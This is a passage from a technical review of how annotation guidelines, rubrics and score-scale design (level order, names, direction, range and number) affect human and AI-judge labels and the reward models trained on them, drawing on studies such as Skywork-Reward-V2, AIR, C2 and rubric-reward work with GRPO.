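Skywork-Reward-V2 and AIR, both from 2025, test the effect of instructions more directly than OpenAI's papers do, because their researchers changed the guidance and trained new models on the resulting labels. Their results seem to conflict. One project got a better reward model when human annotators had more guidance. In the other, an AI judge did the labeling, and the worst of six language models was the one trained on labels made with the most detailed guidelines.

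### Three levels of help for annotators

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered about 40 million comparisons from public datasets and had people and language models check them. For each pair that people checked, language models first wrote five notes: the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, which qualities a user would want, and an annotation guideline for that pair. The models wrote these notes using the conversation and both responses, so each guideline could address how the two responses actually differed. People who checked 500 sets of notes rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

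To find out what helped annotators most, the researchers had the same people label three sets of pairs. For one set, the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. For another, they also had the five notes. For the last, they followed the full protocol, which added instructions for each type of task and let them use search engines and language models. They had to look up facts and have a language model run code, but they made the final judgement themselves. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each set of labels.

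| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The five notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each condition used different pairs, so one set might have contained better data. The researchers drew the sets with similar mixes of task, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, they also trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The full protocol beat the notes by 2.1 points, so better data probably doesn't explain that whole gain. The notes beat the bare condition by only 0.7 points, barely more than the initial difference between sets.

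Even if the notes did help, the guideline's own effect is unknown, because annotators always received it with the other four notes. The list of desired qualities may have much the same effect as a guideline, and a warning that a pair is controversial may make an annotator more cautious. The full protocol doesn't separate these effects either, since it added both tools and further instructions.

The tools probably account for much of the protocol's gain, because annotators who are told to check dates still need a way to find the correct ones. When Liu and colleagues had pairs labeled again, people without language-model tools matched the protocol's labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models given similar human-labeled pairs as examples matched 93% and 84%. This comparison favors methods that resemble the protocol, because the protocol produced the labels that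 counted as correct.

The human labels also influenced training indirectly, as examples for the language models that labeled further pairs. One improved human judgement could therefore change several machine labels, which may explain some of the gain in the table.

Liu and colleagues warn that annotators who follow a set guideline may not record minority preferences. As in the HelpSteer2 study, such a loss wouldn't show up in the benchmark scores. The researchers also used their finished reward models to train language models, which did better than those trained with older reward models. They didn't train language models with the reward models from the three annotation conditions, so the evidence about guidelines covers only the reward models themselves.

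### Six prompts for an AI judge

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an AI judge instead of people. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored four responses to each user request from 0 to 9. The researchers used the scores to form pairs of responses, then trained a smaller language model on those pairs. They repeated this with six judging prompts, keeping the requests and the number of pairs the same.

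They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself. The reward in that loss is

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π and π_ref again give the response probabilities of the trained model and of the model before this step, and β is a constant, here 0.1. A response's reward therefore rises as the model becomes more likely to write it. This evidence reaches a trained language model, but there is no separate reward model along the way.

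The simplest prompt had the judge score one response, with no criteria. The other five had it score two responses separately. Some of these described the score levels, for example calling a 6 or 7 a "strong response with minor room for improvement". Some had the judge list pros and cons before scoring. The most detailed prompt had the judge answer four to seven questions written specifically for that request.

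The researchers repeated the experiment with another judge, Qwen2.5, and then with requests from another dataset. The table shows the trained model's average score on five benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 34.03.

| What the judge did | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored one response | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Scored two responses | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
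| Scored two, with level descriptions | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Scored two, with an explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Scored two, with level descriptions and an explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Scored two, with specific questions and an explanation | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

(Three of the averages printed in the paper don't match its own benchmark scores, so the table gives the means of those scores.)

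All three times, the simplest prompt did best and the specific questions did worst. AIR concludes that developers should prefer simple scoring to detailed guidelines, and suggests that a checklist may narrow what the judge considers.

The experiment supports only part of that advice, because it never combined a guideline with scoring one response at a time. The simplest prompt beat the plain two-response prompt by 1.3 to 2.2 points, and neither contained a guideline, so most of the simplest prompt's advantage comes from showing the judge one response instead of two. Bansal and colleagues got better results from GPT-3.5's comparisons than from its ratings, but the two findings are compatible. Their comparisons asked the judge to pick a winner, whereas the judge here scored each response even when it saw two.

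The level descriptions had no consistent effect. They raised the average in three of the six possible comparisons and lowered it in the other three. They specify how good a response has to be for each score, but not which qualities make it good, so they give the judge little new information.

The specific questions did slight harm. They replaced the level descriptions, so the closest comparison is with the prompt that asked only for an explanation, and they lowered the average by 1.4, 1.1 and 0.2 points relative to it. Benchmarks with AI judges account for about four fifths of the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst prompts in the main experiment. On a group of tests with checkable answers, all six models scored within 0.7 points of one another.

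A likely reason for the harm is that a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote the questions from the user's request without seeing any responses. For a request to summarize a marketing method, the questions were whether the summary was clear and whether the bullet points were concise. Two competent summaries could earn a "yes" to every such question. The judge was also instructed to base its scores partly on the number of "yes" answers. If five questions were about coverage and style and none about accuracy, a summary with an invented claim could satisfy all five and beat an accurate but wordy one that satisfied four.

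Checklists in general may not be the problem. One of the five benchmarks, WildBench, gives its AI judge a checklist for each task, and the model trained on the question-based labels still had the lowest WildBench score of the six in all three experiments.

### Good and bad rubrics for the same pair

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, come closer to testing whether better questions would have helped. They trained two AI judges, which they call verifiers, to reason about two responses and pick the better one. One judge started from the language model Tulu3 and the other from Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. The test pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response looks more polished.

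For each pair, the original language model wrote five rubrics, each with a short analysis and several questions. GPT-5 rated every rubric from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 300 pairs that had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and at least one rated 1 or 2. They measured how often the verifier picked the correct response.

| Rubric in the verifier's prompt | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
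| Picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

In one example, a user wants a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without any extra data structures. The better rubric includes a question about whether the program meets that restriction. The worse one has two conflicting questions, one about whether the program includes a list of results and another about whether it avoids such lists.

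The researchers changed only the verifier's prompt and didn't retrain anything on its choices, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of what retraining would do. Suppose a developer has the Tulu3 verifier label many of these pairs, then trains a reward model on the labels, and that model can tell only whether a response is plain or polished. With good rubrics, the verifier picks the plain, correct response 58.5% of the time, so the model learns to score plain responses higher by log(0.585/0.415), or 0.34. With poor rubrics, it learns to score polished responses higher by 0.42.

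The result is partly circular because GPT-5's instructions reserved the lowest score for rubrics that "would lead evaluators to incorrect judgments" and the highest for those that would lead any evaluator to the correct one. The instructions didn't reveal which response was correct, but GPT-5 can often work out the better response and then rate each rubric by whether it favors that response, so it is unsurprising that highly rated rubrics lead to correct choices.

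Some rubrics even contain the answer. In a math example, the rubric asks whether the response gives the minimum as 72 or wrongly as, say, 120, which are the answers in the two responses. GPT-5 rated it 4. (A version of Qwen3 trained to write helpful rubrics produced this one, but the untrained model asked nearly the same question.)

The experiment is good evidence that a verifier follows its rubric, even when doing so causes errors it would otherwise avoid, but it is weaker evidence about what makes a rubric good. In a less circular test, people would rate the rubrics for clarity and relevance before seeing any responses, and researchers would then check whether those ratings predict the verifier's accuracy.

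Rubrics from a stronger model raise the same problem. Across four benchmarks, the Tulu3 verifier averaged 55.0% without rubrics, 52.8% with rubrics from its original model, and 70.4% with rubrics from a version of Qwen3 four times the size. The larger model was also given both responses, so the questions it wrote may have conveyed its verdict to the verifier.

Kawabata and Sugawara also trained verifiers to reject misleading rubrics and judge without them. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, the ordinary Qwen3 verifier was right 52% of the time and the more critical one 70%. They then used DPO to train language models on the verifiers' choices. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, the more critical verifier raised the win rate from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu3 and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen3. That verifier also had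 better rubrics, so the gain doesn't come only from rejecting misleading ones.

### Naming the difference that matters

A guideline should help when it names the attribute that makes one response better than the other, and hurt when it directs attention to a different attribute. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write rubrics from the user's request alone, then gave those rubrics to a Qwen3 judge. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, average accuracy stayed at 57.0%, but this average combines large gains and large losses.

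| Part of RewardBench 2 | Without rubrics | With rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 30.0% | 41.1% |
| Math | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| Focus | 74.4% | 77.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Safety | 69.6% | 53.4% |

If a user asks for an answer without commas, the request contains the criterion that separates a good response from a bad one, so a rubric based on it will probably check for commas. But if a user asks for help with something dangerous, a rubric based on the request may check whether the response provides that help, which favors the wrong response. Yue and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the same two changes appeared with both other judges that used DeepSeek's rubrics. An AI model also classified a sample of the errors the Qwen3 judge made with rubrics it had written itself. Frequent problems included missing criteria (34.2%) and misaligned or rigid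 ones (24.1%). Telling the judge to treat the rubric as a suggestion didn't solve the problem.

Guidance developed for a different kind of task can also lower a judge's accuracy. The judge's accuracy on factual questions rose from 52.2% to 64.3% with guidance developed for those questions, but fell to about 41% with guidance developed for the focus questions.

This could explain why guidelines seemed to help in one 2025 project and not in the other. The models that wrote guidelines for Liu and colleagues had seen both responses, while the model that wrote questions for He and colleagues had seen neither. But seeing the responses isn't enough, because the Tulu3 model saw both and still wrote rubrics that lowered accuracy. The projects also differ in other ways. People can ignore a guideline that misses the point, but an AI judge may follow it anyway.

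In early trials, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format. Writing down beforehand what each preference was about improved the language models' labels and helped avoid this problem. The researchers thought they had not studied these findings enough to include them in the main paper. Late in the project, they also came to think it might be more useful to have language models describe how two responses differ and to prioritize labeling those pairs.

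If every pair has its own guideline, nothing keeps the guidelines consistent. Suppose half of them call for detail and the other half, for similar requests, call for brevity. Annotators who followed every guideline perfectly would still split their labels evenly between long and short responses. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those labels would learn no preference about length, even if the developer had one.

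Yue and colleagues avoid this by writing separate guidance for each kind of task. A language model drafts several versions from 100 cases with known answers, and the researchers keep the version that makes the judge most accurate on those cases. On new cases from RewardBench 2, this raised the Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.5%. However, the guidance will reproduce any mistakes or biases in the known answers. The researchers also didn't use the improved judgements to train a model.

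A brief search of recent papers found no newer experiment that randomly assigns people to different guidelines for comparing responses and then retrains a reward model, though one may exist. The five notes that Liu and colleagues gave their annotators would be a good starting point. One group could receive all five notes and another the same notes without the guideline. Both groups would judge the same pairs, so differences between sets of pairs could not explain a gap between the reward models. Training each model several times would show whether the gap was larger than chance.

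## AI judges: rewording, reversing and renumbering the rubric

An AI judge can rescore thousands of responses under a different rubric at little cost. Researchers can therefore change one feature of a scale at a time, as survey researchers do with people, and compare the scores. AIR compared only a few judging prompts, whereas newer experiments vary the order, names, direction, range and number of the score levels. None of the newer experiments involved training a reward model, so they show only how these changes affect the judge's scores.

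### The order of the levels

A rubric usually lists its levels from 1 to 5. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that a judge choosing among these levels is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, so it may favor options in certain positions. To separate position from score, they gave six judges each item under ten orders, such as 3-4-5-1-2 and 5-4-3-2-1. Every score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that responds only to the descriptions should pick each position 20% of the time. The table shows the results on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries.

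| Judge | Picked the level listed first | Picked the level listed last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

People given a survey scale lean slightly towards whichever end comes first. AI judges differ even in the direction of this bias, so a developer can't correct for it without testing the particular model. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, left the bias about the same, and extra reasoning didn't reliably remove it.

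The bias matters most when a judge is about equally likely to choose either of two levels. Xu and colleagues estimated how much each position adds to the log-odds that a judge chooses a level. For Gemma-3-27B, these additions had a standard deviation of 0.72. If the judge would otherwise split evenly between a 4 and a 5, a position advantage of 0.72 for the 5 would raise its probability from 50% to σ(0.72), or 67%.

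For most of the judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. The nine-level test used only two of the four datasets. On those two, Xu and colleagues' measure of bias for Gemma-3-27B, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.15 with five levels to 0.22 with nine.

The order of the criteria also affects judges' scores when one prompt asks for several. Moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's scores for how engaging a story is were 0.52 points above their overall average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below it when it came fourth. Question order affected human annotators of hate speech too.

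These effects can change which response wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by their score in the usual order and once by their average score over the ten orders. The top response differed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. The range was 21% to 38% for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. Ties may account for many of these changes, because a judge's whole-number scores in the usual order often tie and averaging over ten orders separates them. A change that only breaks a tie is less serious than one that reverses a clear preference.

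### The names of the levels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept each level's description but replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals. They also tried listing the levels from 5 down to 1. The table shows how many scores changed for the most and least stable of their five judges on BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 responses with a separate rubric for each task.

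| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter grades | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 33% |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 46% |

Most of the changes were by a single point. Some would have happened anyway, because judges don't always give the same score twice, even with the randomness turned off. Li and colleagues didn't rerun the original prompt to measure this. In another experiment on the same benchmark, rerunning an identical prompt changed 3% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 19% of GPT-5-mini's. Such variation could therefore explain much of the effect of Roman numerals on GPT-4o, but is less likely to explain why nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores changed.

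Li and colleagues recommend departing from the usual format, for instance by using letter grades. The evidence for this is weak. With Roman numerals, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.575, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.509 to 0.481. Letter grades slightly lowered both models' correlations.

### Which number means "best"

A judge that follows the rubric should be able to use a scale on which 1 means "excellent" as easily as one on which 5 does. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, a November study, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. They reversed the scale and converted each new score s back to the usual direction as 6 − s. They also ran the original prompt a second time, so that they could compare the effect of reversal with ordinary variation:

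reversal gap = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the original and reversed scales

Agreement here means that the two scores are exactly the same. The table gives results for five of the judges on SummEval.

| Judge | Same score when rerun | Same score on the reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
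| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |

Reversing the scale reduced Gemma-4-31B's agreement four times as much as GPT-5.4's, because Gemma almost always repeats its scores when nothing changes. The two look equally robust in the last column because it doesn't account for this difference. The drop in agreement was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above two percentage points in 30. A larger model wasn't necessarily more robust. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters had a larger drop than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

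On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest gap on consistency, which is whether a summary's claims match the article. Their largest gaps were on coherence or relevance, which require an overall impression. Judges may be steadier when they have something to check a response against, but Kim and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because safety criteria were also strongly affected, even though they are fairly explicit.

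In the German survey about success in life, putting −5 at the bottom of the scale changed how people understood the words beside it. The AI judges had written instructions on which end of the scale was best, but the number still influenced their scores. People might make the same mistake, since none of the survey experiments described so far tested this by reversing the meaning of the numbers.

The main measure counts a change from 5 to 4 the same as a change from 5 to 1, so it can't show whether judges sometimes use the reversed scale backwards or only shift by one level. Using it backwards would do far more damage in training, because the best responses would get the worst scores.

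### The range of the numbers

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could score. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls if one rater consistently scores higher than another.

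| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among judges | Agreement between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement between people and AI judges, and 0–10 the worst. The people may have caused the poor result for 0–10, because the judges agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the others. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women barely changed. A few students who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused the whole drop.

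The best scale also depended on the task. People and AI judges agreed most on a 0–10 scale for chat answers from MT-Bench and on a 0–100 scale for the similarity of two sentences, though each result rests on only 25 items. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but developers should check it on their own task.

Judges differed more clearly from people on subjective tasks. For summaries scored from 0 to 5, the students' agreement was 0.930 and the judges' was 0.573. Individual judges were also less consistent across scales on such tasks. The average agreement between a judge's scores on the three scales was 0.95 for toxicity and 0.74 for chat answers. Some of this inconsistency is random, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1.

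In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own responses to 2,284 tasks under many numerical ranges, then converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. When the prompt asked for a score between 6.2 and 7.2, the judge answered 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80. With a range from 1.3 to 2.04, it often answered 2.0, which converts to about 95. The judge seems to favor familiar round numbers instead of working out where a response belongs within the range.

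Few developers would choose such ranges, but common ones also gave different results. The average score for open-ended requests from Arena-Hard was 97.4 on a 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100. On two mathematics benchmarks, the averages on these three scales differed by at most about 1.3 points.

Two of the ranges, 0 to 10 and −5 to 5, were also used in the German comparison. The German averages rose by 9% of the scale when the numbers started at −5 instead of 0. GPT-5-mini's averages rose by 4.3% on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.7% on average over six benchmarks, and they fell on two of them. The effect may have been smaller partly because the judge's basic instruction was to give a score within a range, with no words beside the lowest number to reinterpret.

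Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges' scores on the 0–5 scale with their scores on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. The converted scores differed by more than 10 points for 5% of responses with Qwen3.7-Plus, 13% with GPT-5.4 and 99% with Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models were generally more robust. With GPT-5-mini, changing the instructions from English to Korean raised the share of responses to coding problems with such differences from 19% to 47%. The researchers did not compare two runs on the same range, so the smaller differences may be ordinary variation.

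### More detail and more levels

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, evaluated judges with a method that exam designers use to check whether questions separate strong students from weak ones. They assumed that each response has a hidden quality θ and that the judge gives it a score of at least k with probability

P(score ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − β_k))

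Here β_k is the threshold for level k, and α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes responses near that threshold. This is close to the ordered-logit model for preference labels. Choi and colleagues fitted separate values of α and the thresholds to four versions of each prompt: the original and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The quality of each response stayed the same across versions.

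They then calculated two measures. One shows how much the range of quality behind each score varies between versions of the prompt, where 0 means no variation. The other is the reliability of the quality estimates:

reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

More detailed instructions mostly made the scores steadier. When seven judges rated dialogue responses, detailed instructions cut the variation between prompts in GPT-4o's naturalness scores from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when GPT-4o also reasoned step by step. Llama 4 Scout hardly improved. Average reliability across the seven judges didn't improve.

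| Criterion | Three levels | Three levels, detailed instructions | Five levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Engagingness | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Going from three levels to five improved reliability, although Choi and colleagues call the gain modest, and seven levels gave no consistent further benefit. Part of the gain is expected, because a score out of five carries more information about the judge's estimate than a score out of three. High reliability doesn't mean the estimates are right, since a judge that always favored longer responses would also score well on this measure.

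People also gain little from ever finer scales, and they usually answer more consistently when every point is labeled, much as the judges did with detailed instructions. If more detail mainly makes a judge less sensitive to small changes in wording, that could explain why level descriptions had no consistent effect in AIR, where each set of labels came from a single wording.

### Avoiding the ends or crowding at the top

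Doctors use the clock-drawing test to look for signs of dementia. The patient draws a clock, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). For *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four language models score 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score. The prompt described all six levels. GPT-5 was the most accurate and came within one point of the human score for 92% of drawings, but it was much less accurate at the ends of the scale.

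| Prompt for GPT-5 | Correct when the human score was 0 | Correct when the human score was 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| Rubric and 30 scored drawings | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Rubric without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

Zhang and colleagues call this central tendency, which also occurs in human raters. To test whether caution about a diagnosis explained this, they removed the medical terms, but the model's scores at the top became even less accurate. A smaller set of drawings from Thailand showed the same pattern.

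Some of the pattern is unavoidable, because an error at the end of a scale can only go towards the middle. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on human scores. GPT-5 scored 34.0% of drawings too close to the middle, compared with 25.6% for the trained model.

The errors at the two ends of the scale also seem to have different causes. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the 97 drawings that deserved it and to only 2 of those that deserved a 1. It could tell many of these drawings apart but set the threshold for a 0 too low. It gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4, so the top score didn't separate perfect drawings from very good ones. Zhang and colleagues see this too as a tendency to avoid the end point, but a judge that merely avoided the top score should still give it more often to the better drawings.

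The researchers stress the clinical consequences of errors at the extremes. But under the cut-off they used, any score up to 3 counts as impaired, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 doesn't change the result of the screening. These errors do hide how severe an impairment is, and a model trained on the scores would learn smaller differences at both ends.

Other judges give the top score too often. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 78.9% of its own responses, so two of them drawn at random would tie at the top about 62% of the time (0.789²). Many were correct answers to mathematics problems and deserved full marks. But the average for open-ended requests was 97.4 out of 100, and it is unlikely that nearly all of those responses were equally good. A judge that sees one response at a time doesn't have to distinguish it from other good ones. Human raters had the same problem in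 Bansal and colleagues' study. Whether a judge avoids the top score or overuses it therefore depends on the model and the task.

### The pull of scored examples

Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after they added one scored example to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In the study, they put a reference answer and its score into each judge's prompt. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give the same score to the responses they were judging. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models showed this most clearly.

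The rubric and its labels stayed the same while the scores changed, so this is an anchoring effect rather than an effect of the scale's labels. The researchers generated worse reference answers for the lower scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reference answer or the score attached to it was responsible. Attaching different scores to the same reference answer would separate the two.

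A reference with the top score didn't draw most scores towards 5. It gave the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human scores, yet it changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, more than any change of order or names did. A large change in a judge's scores can therefore be an improvement, which measuring stability alone wouldn't show.

A judge's own earlier score seems to have less influence. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, judges saw the score they had given under the usual order before scoring again under a different one. The position bias became only 6% weaker. If the earlier score had strongly influenced the judges, they would have repeated it whatever the new order, and the bias would have nearly disappeared.

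People also follow examples. Crowdworkers, for instance, marked more words after seeing examples with whole phrases marked. But annotators who had just read very hateful tweets judged the next ones less harshly, perhaps because the earlier tweets came without official scores to follow.

### What a reward model would learn

A shift that affects all scores equally cancels in comparisons, but a regression reward model learns it. Suppose a judge gives proportionally lower scores on a 0–10 scale than on a 0–5 scale. If a developer scores writing tasks from 0 to 5 and coding tasks from 0 to 10, then converts both to a common range and combines them, the model could learn that coding answers are worse when only the scale differed.

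Position bias doesn't cancel when responses are compared, because it affects some responses more than others. Suppose a judge always gives response A a 4 but, without position bias, would give response B a 4 or a 5 with equal probability. B would then average 4.5, half a point more than A. If the 5's position gives it an advantage of 0.72 in log-odds, B averages 4.67. If the 4 has that advantage instead, B averages 4.33. A regression model would learn a gap of 0.67 under one order and 0.33 under the other. Collecting more scores under the same order wouldn't correct either figure.

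Ties remove information from a judge's scores, as they do from human ratings. Central tendency can also shrink the difference between two scores without making them tie. If a judge scores the worst responses 1 instead of 0 and the best 4 instead of 5, a regression model learns a gap of 3 points instead of 5. The best responses still win comparisons with the worst, but they now tie with responses that deserve a 4.

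A scored example can have a similar effect. If a reference with a score of 3 pulls the scores of both a weak and a good response towards 3, the difference between them shrinks. If each prompt has its own reference, the reward may also depend on which reference the developer chose.

### Fixes and the evidence for them

The best evidence is for shuffling the rubric's levels. Xu and colleagues had a judge score each response with the levels in several different orders, averaged the scores, and measured their correlation with human scores. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The gain was clear in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

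Li, Dou and colleagues found that listing the levels in a single random order usually lowered the judge's correlation with human scores. In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling the judge to ignore the order of the levels left its order bias almost unchanged. Describing the levels in running prose instead of a list made the bias 21% stronger, and adding worked examples for both ends of the scale made it 34% weaker.

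In the reversal study, Kim and colleagues found that averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But this method uses two scores instead of one. When they compared it with averaging two normal scores and with averaging two reversed scores, mixing the directions was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, mixing beat two normal scores by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed scores by only 0.2, so most of the gain was available from the reversed scale alone.

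A prompt can also state what the highest number is for. In the study of numerical ranges, Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent response. With a range from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of mathematics scores that differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3%. For open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. The instruction makes scores more comparable across ranges, but it does nothing to separate good responses from excellent ones, and most responses already had full marks on the 0–5 scale used for comparison.

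Averaging over score probabilities could do that. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and the developer can calculate

expected score = 1 · p₁ + 2 · p₂ + 3 · p₃ + 4 · p₄ + 5 · p₅

If a judge choosing between 4 and 5 gives the 5 a probability of 0.9 for one response and 0.6 for another, the most likely score is 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6. Xu and colleagues approximated expected scores by sampling scores at random and averaging them. Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, but the other five judges didn't improve, and position bias remained in all six. The average includes any bias in the probabilities. Asato and colleagues, cited in Kim and colleagues' reversal study, try to correct for that bias by asking models for random numbers and measuring which ones come up most often.

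Human-scored examples address the meaning of the levels more directly. The 30 scored drawings helped GPT-5 much more with perfect clocks than with the worst drawings. Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting a judge's scores afterwards using human ones, but they haven't tested this. Such a correction could change the value of each score but couldn't separate responses that received the same score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 drawings that deserved a 0, and a correction would treat them the same as drawings that deserved a 1. The image model trained on human scores had a lower average error than GPT-5 with examples (0.52 compared with 0.56), but it needed a large set of human-scored drawings. A developer with that many human scores could train a reward model on them directly.

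## Rubric rewards: telling excellent answers from good ones

A developer can also skip the reward model and use an AI judge's verdicts on a rubric directly as the reward. OpenAI's yes-or-no propositions about refusals worked much like this. Developers now write separate criteria for each prompt and use them for medical, scientific and creative tasks. Rewording a criterion can change the reward immediately, and several of these experiments measure the effects on a trained language model.

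### A weighted share of criteria

The usual rubric reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a response satisfies:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Each c is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is a weight. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 3 points for the right diagnosis, 2 for recommending a scan and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets a reward of 5/6, or about 0.83.

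Unequal answers can tie at the maximum. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers both mention it. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about how the white solid dissolves in acid. Both get full marks, although the researchers prefer the answer without the irrelevant detail. (Sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the answer they prefer contains an error, which the rubric misses too.)

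Ties matter because of how these projects train their models. Most use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same prompt and calculates for each one

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets full marks, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. HelpSteer2's five-point scale has the same ceiling, and successful training makes answers reach it more often. In an *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, the number of test responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 after training.

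### Rubrics instead of ratings

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger language model wrote a rubric from a reference answer and labeled each criterion "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". For the weighted reward, the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, chosen by hand, as Meta's researchers had done with the margins for Llama 2.

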